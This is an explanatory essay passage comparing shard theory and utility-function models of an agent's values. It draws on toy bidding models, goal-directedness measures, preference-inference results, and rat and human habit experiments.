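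Pope's early descriptions suggest that he never expected sharp boundaries between shards. He imagined a network with three layers. One can call it a single agent, or call each layer an agent that passes messages to the next, and training is the same either way. Dividing it into agents is informative only if the layers specialize. Suppose that one layer handles mathematics, another helps people and a third manipulates them, and that each reward changes only the layer responsible. The helping layer would then never come to value solving equations. Real training is much messier, so Pope thought of shards as dense regions in a continuous spread of computations.

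Shards can fairly be compared to towns on a population map, which are real although no line in the landscape marks where they end. But a mapmaker can count houses, and the shard theorists hadn't said what a researcher should count in a network. Turner has agreed that the theory needs more precision and gave this as a reason for studying a small maze-solving network. He also pointed out that a prediction can be clear enough to check even when the reasoning behind it is informal.

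### Older and neighbouring theories

One reader of the original essay thought most of its claims were at least roughly true, but almost none of the true ones were new, because work on predictive processing and multi-agent models of the mind had already covered them. The reader found the new claims confused, including the one about what genes can't do, and complained that the new vocabulary made existing research harder to find.

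Another reader pointed to a precedent for the idea of bids in the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet's account of the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Different regions of its brain handle different behaviours, such as fleeing a predator or tracking prey. Each region sends a signal, which Guyenet also calls a bid, to a structure called the striatum. A nearby predator strengthens the bid for fleeing, and the striatum lets the strongest bid through. The reader saw this as independent support for shard theory. It supports the claim that context-dependent bids compete, but the competition could work the same way if every bidder were inborn.

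Subagent models explain a mind as a group of smaller agents, each with its own utility function. Chan saw two main differences between these models and shard theory. First, shards needn't be rational agents, since a shard may be little more than a reflex that is inactive most of the time. Second, shards must come from reinforcement, whereas subagents may have inborn desires.

Kaj Sotala, whose essays describe multi-agent models of the mind, replied that his own subagents were much closer to shards than this. They can be inactive for long periods, and some only carry out learned habits. They send competing bids to a selection mechanism, which takes into account past rewards and which subagents have predicted well. He gave the example of a person whose anger often does harm, in whom reward may strengthen a rule that replaces the anger with a feeling of confusion. It will then look as though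 part of the person wants to suppress anger, when there is only a learned rule. Chan agreed that this was closer to shard theory than to the subagent models he had in mind, and found the word "agent" odd for a habit. Sotala had come to prefer "subsystems" or "parts".

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, divides the brain into a large learning subsystem, which starts from scratch, and a much smaller steering subsystem, which is mostly inborn. Chan had assumed that complex drives such as disgust belonged to the steering subsystem, and that shard theory differed by leaving them to learning. Byrnes said that this mixed up several things. The physical reaction of disgust, including the facial expression and feelings, is inborn, while the concept of disgust is part of the learned world model. People also learn which thoughts trigger the reaction, such as the thought of licking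 an armpit. Inborn circuits in the brainstem combine these learned signals with direct taste and smell signals, so a foul taste can cause disgust without any learning. Byrnes more or less accepts that genes supply only rewards, learning algorithms and a few simple reactions, so his account is compatible with much of shard theory, but it describes the inborn part in more detail.

### Bids and grades

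According to Pope and Turner, values bid for options and vary with context, whereas a utility function grades options and stays fixed. A grade is a number given to a finished plan so that a planner can compare it with other plans. A bid can act earlier, by bringing an option to mind. For example, the thought of juice can make a child think of the kitchen, which the child must do before comparing it with other options.

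At any single moment, bidding and grading can differ only slightly, because the bids for each plan a person is considering add up to a grade for that plan. Unlike a utility function, these grades can change when the person walks into another room, even if she has learned nothing new about what the plans would lead to.

### A toy model

Shard theory doesn't specify how bids combine, but a small model shows one way they could. It is only an illustration, and Pope and Turner didn't propose it. Let the probability of an action depend on the total push behind it:

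P(action) ∝ exp(sum over shards of activation in this context × bid for the action)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp is the exponential function, which turns any total into a positive number. Dividing each of these numbers by their sum gives the probabilities.

The supermarket shopper has a sweet shard that bids 2 for sweets and a health shard that bids 1.5 for fruit. These bids are fixed, but how active each shard is varies.

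| Context | Sweet shard's activation | Health shard's activation | Push for sweets | Push for fruit | Chance of sweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the aisle | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 75% |
| At home | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 25% |

The push for sweets is 1.1 stronger than the push for fruit in the aisle and 1.1 weaker at home, so the odds shift from three to one in favour of sweets to three to one against.

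The model can also produce the detour without a separate dislike of temptation. This assumes that a shard's bid for a plan is the sum of its bids for the possible results, each multiplied by the result's probability. At home, the shopper knows that if she walks down the sweets aisle, she has a 75 per cent chance of buying sweets and will otherwise buy fruit. If she avoids the aisle, she will buy fruit. The total push for the aisle is 0.2 × 2 × 0.75 + 1.0 × 1.5 × 0.25, or 0.675, and the push for the detour is 1.5, so she has about a 70 per cent chance of planning the detour. If she made the same choice while looking at the sweets, she would have about a 70 per cent chance of picking the aisle.

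If a fixed utility function replaced the bids in the same formula, it would give the same odds at home and in the aisle, because she knows equally well in both places what sweets and fruit are. A defender could again redefine the outcomes, this time by where she buys the sweets, and fit both percentages perfectly. But fitting them gives little support to the toy model either, since it used two bids and four activations to reproduce two numbers.

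### Attempts at a formal version

The formula has a close relative in published mathematics. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each part of a network by the probabilities it would give to the outcomes if it acted alone. They combine the parts by a rule called logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = (1/Z) · P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … · Pₙ(o)^βₙ

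Here o is an outcome, each β is the weight of one part, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. On its own and fully active, the sweet shard would choose sweets 88 per cent of the time, and the health shard would choose fruit 82 per cent of the time. With their activations in the aisle as the weights, the probability of choosing sweets is again 75 per cent. Lee and colleagues require the weights to sum to one, which the activations don't, but rescaling fixes this.

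Logarithmic pooling suits neural networks because the last step in most of them converts a score for each option into a probability with the same exponential formula. Any way of splitting the scores into parts that sum to the originals is therefore a logarithmic pool.

Lee and colleagues then ask when every part gains from being in the pool. They measure an outcome's value to a part by the logarithm of the probability the part assigns to that outcome. With only two outcomes, the parts can't all gain. If the outcomes are sweets and fruit, for example, any compromise gives the sweet shard fewer sweets than it would choose alone, and the health shard less fruit.

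With three or more outcomes, both shards can gain from pooling. Suppose there is also a fruit and nut bar, which each shard on its own would choose 60 per cent of the time. The sweet shard would choose sweets almost all the rest of the time and fruit only once in 10,000 choices, while the health shard would do the reverse. Pooled with equal weights, they choose the bar about 98 per cent of the time. Each shard's expected score rises from about −0.67 to −0.60, because each would almost never choose the other's second choice. But some collections of parts are incompatible, meaning that no positive weights let them all gain.

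The result depends on how the parts combine. If the agent instead picked one shard at random and took the action that shard favoured, no shard could gain unless another lost. Chan gives a brief example of this kind, in which the agent follows one shard at a time and follows stronger shards more often. Shard theory doesn't specify which rule brains or networks use, so it doesn't yet predict whether shards can benefit from one another's presence.

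This mathematics also doesn't identify any shards. A push of 2.0 for sweets could come from one part or from ten parts that contribute 0.2 each, and the behaviour would be identical. Lee and colleagues analyse a single step, omit the context from their notation, and don't derive the parts from a history of rewards. They formalize how influences combine, but the claim that reinforcement created those influences needs separate support.

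*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* focuses on context. It describes one shard that favours doughnuts and another that favours being thin, each with bidding power that varies by situation. The doughnut shard has 10 bids when there is a doughnut in the room, 5 when there is one next door and 1 in front of a mirror. The thinness shard has 1, 1 and 10 bids in the same situations. If there are doughnuts both in the room and next door, one could add the doughnut shard's bids to get 15 or multiply them to get 50. This choice matters a great deal, as does whether a second doughnut in the same room should count as much as the first. The paper proposes settling such questions by experiment, using a simulated agent that moves around a grid of squares containing doughnuts and mirrors.

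A reader discussing that proposal asked what would stop someone from explaining any behaviour by saying that a shard had bid for it. The answer was that shards should be reasonably farsighted and maximize expected utility. This makes the theory easier to refute, but it also turns shards back into the rational subagents that Chan had distinguished them from. Another suggestion on the forum is to give each shard a limited concern for the future. For instance, a kindness shard would accept a slightly less kind act now if it led to much more kindness later, but would refuse a very unkind act whatever the later benefit.

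Some engineers have built a similar structure into software without claiming to test shard theory. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes agents whose actions depend on the context and on ten numbers, which measure how strongly the context activates each of the ten basic human values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The context includes the agent's long-term memory as well as its surroundings. This resembles the activations in the toy model, but the designers took their values from psychology, whereas shard theory says that an agent's history of reinforcement determines its values.

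*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* also says that a shard model of a particular agent fails if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts the agent's behaviour. The model also fails if the only function that works amounts to a list of situations with a move for each.

A researcher could apply this standard to the toy model. With two shards, 20 contexts and 10 possible actions, the model has 40 activations and 20 bids, so the researcher has 60 numbers to choose. A complete record of the agent's behaviour would contain 180 independent probabilities, nine for each context. If the 60 numbers closely reproduce the 180, the two shards summarize what the agent does. If the researcher has to add another shard for every few contexts, the model is becoming a list of what the agent does in each context.

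## How the two accounts can be tested against each other

Rohin Shah objects that utility functions over whole histories explain behaviour only trivially, because some such function fits any behaviour. A shard model with enough triggers also fits any behaviour, so researchers can test the two accounts only in restricted forms. The utility function must range over a short list of outcomes that its defenders name in advance, and the shards must be few and have stated triggers. A test compares one restricted model of each type, and the failure of one doesn't refute every other model of its type.

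### Scoring the shopper's choices

In the toy model, the shopper had a 75 per cent chance of choosing sweets in the aisle and a 25 per cent chance at home. Suppose an observer records equal numbers of her choices in the two places and finds exactly these frequencies. A standard way to score a model is to calculate its loss on each choice she made, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that choice, measured in nats. The loss is zero if the model assigned her choice a probability of 100 per cent, and 0.693 nats if it assigned 50 per cent.

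A utility function with one value for sweets and one for fruit has to give the same prediction in both places. Its best prediction is 50 per cent, which gives a loss of 0.693 nats per choice. The context model assigns a probability of 75 per cent to three-quarters of her choices and 25 per cent to the rest, so its average loss is 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386, or 0.562 nats.

Over 100 choices, the context model leads by about 13 nats. But it has two adjustable numbers, the strength of her preference in each place, while the utility function has one. An extra number can never make the best fit worse, so the observer should subtract a penalty for it. One common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, sets the penalty at half the natural logarithm of the number of observations, which is about 2.3 nats here. The remaining lead of 10.8 nats corresponds to odds of roughly 48,000 to one for the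 context model, if the observer initially considered the two models equally likely. Over 10 choices, the expected lead is only 1.3 nats and the penalty is about 1.2, so the two nearly cancel.

This comparison counts only against a utility function whose outcomes are "sweets" and "fruit". A utility function that also distinguishes where she buys them has two adjustable numbers, like the context model, and ties with it. The two make the same predictions for the aisle and the home, so only data from some other situation could separate them.

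### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this sort of scoring into a general test. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that it sometimes helps to predict a system by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires. It doesn't help with a falling stone, since "it wants to reach the ground" fails to explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room near this temperature" and "if it's colder than this, start heating" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues call a system an agent when they describe it by its goal, and a device when they describe it by its responses to inputs. If the observer starts with even odds, then

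P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to the system's actions, and D is the same average for the device descriptions. Averaging penalises flexibility, because a family of descriptions that could fit almost anything has to spread its probability over many behaviours, which leaves less for the one that occurred.

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, the triangle's next move depended on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. This gives 24 contexts with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rule tables. In the agent descriptions, the triangle headed for one of the balloons, with some errors. The losses, in nats, were as follows.

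| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 64.5 | 92.1 with one fixed goal, 30.3 with switching allowed |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The path that changes direction halfway matters most for shard theory. A model of an agent with one fixed goal explains this path worse than a table of reflexes does, but a model of an agent that can switch goals explains it far better than either. Each switch adds a few nats to the loss, so switching helps only if it is rare. A shard theorist would welcome this result, but the model treats the timing of each switch as random. A shard model would have to predict that timing to justify its extra triggers.

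The formula doesn't describe what happens inside the system. Orseau and colleagues point out that one of the networks in the Go program AlphaGo can play at a high level just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. "It wants to win at Go" is still a much shorter description of that network than a list of its weights. So a system can count as an agent on this test without computing a utility function.

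The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. The ones on the grid had almost no memory, whereas a context in shard theory can include thoughts and memories. At the other extreme, if any computer program counts as a device and running time is ignored, some devices will contain a complete planner with a goal. An agent can then be described as a device by including that planner's program, so the agent description's advantage can't exceed the program's length, however much behaviour is observed. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective.

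### How much of the behaviour a goal explains

Instead of choosing between a goal and a table of responses, one can ask how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call their answer maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision with k options, the goal's prediction is

P(d | s) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d in situation s)

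and the score is

MEG = the highest average of [log P(d | s) − log(1/k)] for any β

The average is over what the agent actually does. The number β represents how reliably the agent gets what it wants, so an unreliable agent can still score above zero. When there are several decisions, their scores are summed, and the predictions take later decisions into account.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese on its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has a log loss of 0.50 nats and a random guess has a log loss of 0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because either behaviour would be unlikely by chance.

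The shopper's score depends on what counts as an outcome. If utility depends only on what she buys, the score is zero, because her choices in the two places cancel out. If utility can also depend on where she is, the score is 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131 nats per choice, the same as the context model's advantage in the earlier comparison. MacDermott and colleagues recommend a similar adjustment for agents that follow instructions, whose goals make sense only if the outcome includes the instruction.

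Researchers who measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) avoid the triviality objection by leaving the agent's own actions out of the list of outcomes. If the actions were on the list, every agent with a fixed response to each situation would get the highest possible score. For the same reason, scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little. But a researcher who leaves out something the agent cares about may get a misleadingly low score. A MEG score also applies only to the situations in which the researcher measures it. Two almost identical agents can get very different scores if one early choice sends them to different parts of their world. And in a large world, the calculation may take too long to be practical.

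Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think the problems are more fundamental. They argue that running towards the cheese is consistent with the mouse wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. One of MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments shows the difficulty. They widened the target area on a grid from one square to as many as four, and computed the best way to reach it. The score for the true goal fell as the target grew, because more routes succeeded by luck. But when they searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

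Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If both mice want the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. The calculation then grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

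That seems right, but it does little to weaken a comparison between shards and utility functions, which is a comparison of models anyway. Once both sides agree on a list of outcomes and contexts, which model predicts better is a matter of fact. The choice of list is still open to dispute, and most of the disagreement between the two sides will end up being about that choice.

### Separating wants from mistakes

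When an agent does something that its supposed utility function doesn't favour, a defender can call the action a mistake. The shopper might value her health above all and lose her self-control in the aisle. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour puts almost no limit on such explanations. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function here describes what she wants, so it is closer to a utility function than to a training signal. The planner turns her wants into actions, and it contains all her biases. The pair explains her behaviour π if

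p(R) = π

Any reward function at all can satisfy this equation, because one possible planner ignores R and always produces π.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we cannot work out what a person wants by choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Three absurd explanations are always almost as simple as the simplest one available: she wants nothing and acts by rote, she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, or she wants the opposite and always picks the worst option. A program for any of these can generate her behaviour by running the simplest explanation that fits, so it needs at most a few extra lines.

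Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't settle whether someone wants a thing or its opposite. If one explanation fits the behaviour, so does another in which the reward function's sign is reversed and the planner reverses it back, and the two are about equally simple. For example, the explanation that a shopper wants to protect her health and usually succeeds is about as simple as the explanation that she wants to ruin it and usually fails.

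Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would find reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones. One of their reasons concerns anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. A full account of someone's wants and biases would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

More observation wouldn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. All these explanations therefore make the same predictions, so the result doesn't prevent a test of whether a utility function or a shard model predicts better. But it does mean that a utility function could predict better without describing what the person wants.

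The toy shard model has a similar gap, because reversing the signs of a shard's activations and its bids leaves every prediction unchanged. A theorist can rule this out only by assuming that activations are positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions that separate wants from mistakes "normative", and argue that people must share some of them because we often agree about what someone else wants. Their proof leaves out the agent's history of reinforcement, which shard theorists might use as evidence. If a researcher could predict the bids from that history before seeing any choices, fewer explanations would remain.

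### Preferences that change with the context

*Reason-Based Rationalization* (Dietrich and List, 2013) describes a third possibility. The agent treats each option as a bundle of properties and has one fixed ranking, but the context determines which properties matter to it. It ranks the options by those properties alone.

They illustrate this with four guests choosing fruit at a dinner party. Bonnie always takes the largest fruit. Pauline is polite, so she avoids taking the last fruit of any kind, and only then considers size. Coco doesn't mind which fruit he gets unless the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit. The smell then makes him hungry, and he takes the largest. William is as polite as Pauline until he smells chocolate, and then he chooses like Bonnie.

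Pauline's choices depend on what else is in the basket, but she cares about the same things every time. A single utility function describes her well if good manners count as part of the outcome. William's concerns themselves change, which makes him the guest who most resembles an agent made of shards. The toy model has nearly the same structure, because its bids were fixed and only the activations varied. The difference is that its activations varied by degree. Dietrich and List don't try to explain why chocolate has this effect on William. A shard theorist would look for the answer in his past rewards.

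One strength of the model is that it can be proved wrong. Once a researcher has listed the properties, an agent contradicts the model if it treats two options differently in the same context even though they have the same listed properties. The researcher can rescue the model by adding properties to the list, so a short list is more informative.

Dietrich and List prove that one can always rewrite an agent like William as an agent whose concerns never change, by adding the presence of chocolate to the things he always cares about. The rewritten model makes the same choices in every context that the original covers, but the two can make different predictions about new ones. Suppose an observer has seen William behave greedily only when there was chocolate-covered fruit in the basket. In one model, the smell of chocolate makes him forget his manners, while in the other, he cares less about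 manners when chocolate-covered fruit is one of his options. If someone opens a box of chocolates in the next room, the first model predicts that he will be greedy and the second that he will be polite. Dietrich and List argue that a model with the wrong psychology is more likely to fail in new contexts, because it fitted the old ones by coincidence.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) move further from utility functions in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They model human decisions as pattern completion, in which the brain samples a likely next state given a sequence of earlier ones, much as a language model samples the next word. In this model, a person behaves differently at the office and among friends because different behaviour fits the pattern in each place.

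Pattern completion makes no reference to utilities, yet it can cover as much behaviour as a utility theory. Even careful weighing of costs and benefits could be a pattern that someone has learned to continue. But this wide scope is only a weak recommendation, because a utility function over histories can fit any behaviour at all. Whether pattern completion is more parsimonious depends on what one counts, since it uses a single operation where a utility theory needs both a set of values and a planner, but that operation works on vast memories. Leibo and colleagues themselves hold that usefulness is the only standard for judging a theory. Under pattern completion, a habit can continue just because it is familiar, whereas shard theory predicts that past reward has an effect beyond that of familiarity.

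### Three diagnostic tests

MacDermott and colleagues suggest telling real goals from spurious ones by changing the agent's situation. A real goal should still predict what the agent does, while a spurious one may have fitted only the original conditions. An experimenter can change the outcome, the cues or the available means. Shards can be anything from reflexes to planners, so the table contrasts the two extremes.

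| Test | One fixed utility function | A shard that works like a reflex | A shard that bids for plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the outcome worse and keep the cues | Stops once it knows | Carries on for a while | Stops if what it aims at has gone |
| Change the cues and keep the outcome | Makes the same choice | Acts only when the cue is there | Tries harder when the cue is there |
| Block the usual means | Finds another way if it is worth the cost | Repeats the old action or gives up | Finds another way while the context keeps it active |

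In the first test, known as outcome devaluation, the experimenter might make the sweets taste bad and let the shopper find out. If she still reaches for them when she sees the packet, a utility function over what she eats can't easily explain it. If she stops, her behaviour is still consistent with shard theory, because a shard that bids for plans should respond to what her world model predicts. The test can also show what such a shard aims at. For example, if a child keeps asking for juice after it has stopped being sweet, the child wanted more than sweetness.

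Changing the cues is the best test of the most sophisticated version of shard theory, since a planning shard and a utility function may produce the same behaviour in the other two tests. The cue must carry no information about the outcome, because both accounts expect such information to affect choices. For example, a bakery smell that indicates fresh bread should affect someone's choice on either account. The shard theorist must also predict beforehand which cue will affect the choice and in which direction.

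Suppose the theorist says that the sight of sweets triggers the shopper's sweet shard. The experimenter then puts a bowl of sweets in front of her at home and offers her the usual choice ten times. The shard model predicts that she will choose sweets 75 per cent of the time. The simple utility function still predicts 50 per cent, and the one that treats sweets at home as a separate outcome predicts 25. If she chooses sweets eight times, the odds favour the shard model by about 6 to 1 over the simple utility function and by 729 to 1 over the one based on place. This time the comparison needs no penalty for extra parameters, because all three predictions came before the data. A defender of utility functions could have tied with the shard model by defining the outcomes by whether the sweets were in view, but only by adopting the shard model's claim about what matters to her.

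If she chooses sweets no more often when the bowl is there, this particular shard model is wrong. Shard theory in general might still be right about where her values came from. Reinforcement can strengthen a habit of checking one's choices for consistency, and a person with that habit could look like a utility maximizer in all three tests.

The experimenter could block the usual means by closing the sweets aisle and putting the sweets at the far end of the shop. A reflex would not get the shopper to them there. A utility function over what she buys predicts that she will walk there whenever the sweets are worth the extra steps, whatever she passes on the way. A planning shard would also send her towards them, but its influence should fade if the walk takes her out of sight of anything sweet and past things that activate her health shard. The experimenter can learn more by varying what lies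 along the detour than by only seeing whether she takes it.

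## Evidence from people and animals

Psychologists were running outcome devaluation tests on rats about forty years before Pope and Turner wrote about shards. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the standard design, which goes back to the work of Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Later the experimenter gives it free pellets and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, so it comes to dislike the taste of the pellets. Control rats get the same pellets and injections, but on separate days from each other, and they go on liking the pellets. Both groups then return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, so that the rats can't learn during the test that pressing leads to something nasty.

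After moderate training, the rats that dislike the pellets press less than the control rats, so they must have been pressing because they expected a pellet and wanted it. Psychologists call this goal-directed action. After much longer training, the two groups often press equally, even though the rats that dislike the pellets would refuse one if offered it. Psychologists call this a habit.

The habit is hard to explain with a utility function over food, but neither result tests shard theory severely, since the theory is compatible with the behaviour of both kinds of rat. Many theories predict that context affects choice. Shard theory also attributes this effect to past reinforcement, so evidence for shards in particular would have to show that connection.

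### How much reward makes a habit

Bouton's laboratory found that rewards don't build habits simply by accumulating, so counting a rat's rewards doesn't predict when its lever pressing will become habitual. When rats can press for pellets throughout a long session, about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit. In another experiment, pressing produced pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once they disliked the pellets, which indicates that the pressing had not become a habit.

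A pellet became available after a random interval that averaged 30 seconds, so the rats earned nothing in about half of the tones. The researchers compared rats that could earn a pellet in every tone with rats that could earn one in only half of them, keeping the total number of rewards the same. Only the rats with the reliable tone formed a habit, and the result was the same with six-second tones. But when the cue was a lever sliding into the box, habits formed whether or not it reliably led to food, perhaps because the lever was harder to ignore.

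Bouton's explanation is that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once they can predict the result. This is compatible with shard theory, since the two groups had different reinforcement histories, but it does not follow from the theory. Under the simple update rule that trained the litter robot, a tone without a pellet has a reward of zero and changes nothing, so the rule does not predict a difference between the two groups.

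### Habits stay where they formed

Bouton and a colleague next trained rats in boxes that differed in smell, appearance and feel. The rats learned to press the lever in box A and then had much more practice in box B. After the experimenters made the pellets unpleasant in both boxes, the rats pressed out of habit in box B, but in box A their pressing was goal-directed again. In a similar experiment, rats with a habit in box B were also goal-directed in box C, where they had never pressed a lever.

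These results are some of the best animal evidence for shard theory. The rats pressed the lever for pellets in one box and held back in another, even though the pellets were equally unpleasant in every box. A utility function over pellets can't explain that difference. The rats had acquired two influences on their lever pressing through working for food, and the surroundings determined which one controlled it.

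However, only the influence that responded to the pellets' value transferred to a new box. An observer who knew only how much the rats liked pellets would have predicted their behaviour better in the unfamiliar box than in the familiar one. This is almost the reverse of the pattern suggested earlier for AI systems under competitive pressure, whose choices would fit a utility function best in the situations they meet most often. Bouton thinks the rats' pattern makes sense, because an animal in a new place has to find out what its actions produce there.

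Habitual behaviour can also become goal-directed again without a change of place. This happened in one experiment when rats with an established lever-pressing habit spent a single session earning sugar pellets instead of their usual grain, or the reverse. In another, eating an unrelated food in the home cage for half an hour just before the test had the same effect. Bouton concludes that a habit suppresses the original goal-directed learning without erasing it. He compares this to finding himself driving to work on a Sunday when he had meant to go to the grocery store, and still being able to get to the store once he noticed.

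He suggests that a surprising food may count as a change of context, and that context can include the time, hunger, stress, drugs and the animal's other behaviour. That may be true, but it gives his theory the same weakness as shard theory, because almost any exception can be explained as a change of context. He also suggests, more speculatively, that surprise restores attention.

Researchers have looked in the brain for the switch from goal-directed action to habit. With practice, control over a rat's behaviour passes from one part of the striatum to another. In the prefrontal cortex, using drugs to silence the prelimbic area reduced responses that rats had practised moderately, while silencing the infralimbic area reduced responses they had practised extensively. The devaluation test showed that both responses were goal-directed in these rats, so the infralimbic cortex may control well-practised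 behaviour whether it is goal-directed or habitual. Without that test, the results would have suggested that the prelimbic cortex controls goal-directed actions and the infralimbic cortex controls habits. Anyone who hopes to find shards by mapping them onto parts of a brain or network could make the same mistake.

Whether behaviour looks habitual or goal-directed can also depend on what counts as one action. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes rats that learned two sequences of responses, each earning a different outcome. When experimenters devalued one outcome, the individual responses didn't change, so they looked like habits. But the rats performed the sequence that led to that outcome less often. They chose sequences for their outcomes and carried out the parts automatically.

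### Does reward build the habit?

Shards, by definition, grow out of reinforcement. Habits might not, and researchers disagree about this.

*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* outlines an account in which an animal uses its rewards and punishments to estimate the long-run value of each action in each situation. It then acts on the stored estimate without considering what the action will lead to now. This is called model-free learning, because it doesn't use a world model. On this account, a rat keeps pressing a lever for nasty pellets because its estimate dates from when they were nice. Like a utility, the estimate is a single number, but it is attached to an action in a situation rather than to an outcome.

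Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, argue for an older idea, that a situation can trigger an action directly. In their computational model, taking an action in a situation strengthens the tendency to take it there again, whatever the result. A rule of this kind can be written as

H → H + α(1 − H)

where H is the strength of the habit and α is the learning rate. If the habit starts at zero and α is 0.1, ten repetitions bring its strength to about 0.65 and twenty bring it to 0.88. Nothing in the rule refers to reward. Reward can still matter indirectly, because a goal-directed animal repeats what pays and so builds up the habit.

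| | Goal-directed planning | Model-free learning | Habits without values |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the animal stores | What each action leads to, and what that is worth | The average past payoff of each action in each situation | How often it has taken each action in each situation |
| When the outcome becomes unpleasant | It stops | It continues until new experience lowers the estimate | It continues until it has repeated something else often enough |
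| When it repeats an action without reward | No new reason to act | The estimate stays at zero or falls | The habit grows |

The model of Miller and colleagues reproduces the main findings on habits, including that they persist after the reward loses its value and that they form at different speeds under different reward schedules. It also explains why people and animals in choice experiments tend to repeat their last choice more often than its results justify.

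In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on people, most of whom trained for four or five days. One task independently varied how often participants chose an option and how much it paid. In another, participants followed instructions about what to choose and earned nothing for their choices. In the later test, people had stronger habits for options they had chosen more often, and habits seem to be able to form without external reward.

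A shard theorist could reply that following an instruction correctly is satisfying, so participants would have got more satisfaction from the options they were told to choose more often. The experiment can't rule this out. But if the reply is wrong, some learned, context-dependent influences on people's behaviour aren't shards, and to predict an agent's behaviour a researcher must know what it has repeatedly done as well as what brought it reward.

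The same participants also took four established habit tests, and the measures didn't agree. None matched participants' reports of their everyday habits. This makes it risky to pool evidence from different tests as if they all measured the same thing.

### People are harder to turn into creatures of habit

In one much-cited experiment, people who had practised a simple response for long enough kept making it after its reward had lost its value. Nebe and colleagues report that two studies with larger samples failed to replicate this. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues tried several designs, and extended training did not produce habits in any of them.

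This appears to favour the utility account, since people stopped acting for a reward once it had lost its value. Nebe and colleagues suspect that the training was too short and that the experimenters made the change in value too obvious. Bouton suggests instead that the participants may have formed habits, and that something in the procedure then switched them back to goal-directed action. His results with rats make this plausible, but it would be hard to refute without specifying what caused the switch. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* has since reported a method that does produce habits in people.

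Several experiments suggest that people can deliberately override a habitual response only if they have more than about 600 milliseconds to respond. A learned influence may therefore be active without showing up in the final choice. In shard theory's terms, it bids and loses. Someone who watched only a person's unhurried choices would miss such a shard, but might still predict those choices well enough.

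Much of what people do outside the laboratory seems to be habitual. Wendy Wood and colleagues estimated in 2002 that people perform around half of their everyday behaviours automatically. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) prompted 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week to report what they were doing. They separated two roles of habit that earlier estimates had combined. Habit can start an action, as when someone gets into her car at eight without thinking, and it can help her carry the action out smoothly, as when she changes gear. Habit started 65 per cent of the reported behaviours and helped people carry out 88 per cent. Of all the reported behaviours, 76 per cent were in line with what the person intended.

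The University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by "autopilot", not choice, finds new study* (2025) also reports that 46 per cent of behaviours were both started by habit and in line with intentions. The remaining figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | As intended | Not as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Started by habit | 46% | 19% |
| Not started by habit | 30% | 5% |

Most habitual behaviour was what the person meant to do anyway, so the headline's contrast between autopilot and choice is overstated. An agent with a utility function and a limited capacity for thought would have good reason to form such habits. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* gives the example of looking both ways before crossing a street, which people should do even when there is no traffic. The utility account has more difficulty explaining the 19 per cent of behaviours that habit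 started but the person did not intend. People's intentions matched about 71 per cent of the behaviours that habit started and about 86 per cent of the others, so habit does seem to make people somewhat less likely to act as they intend.

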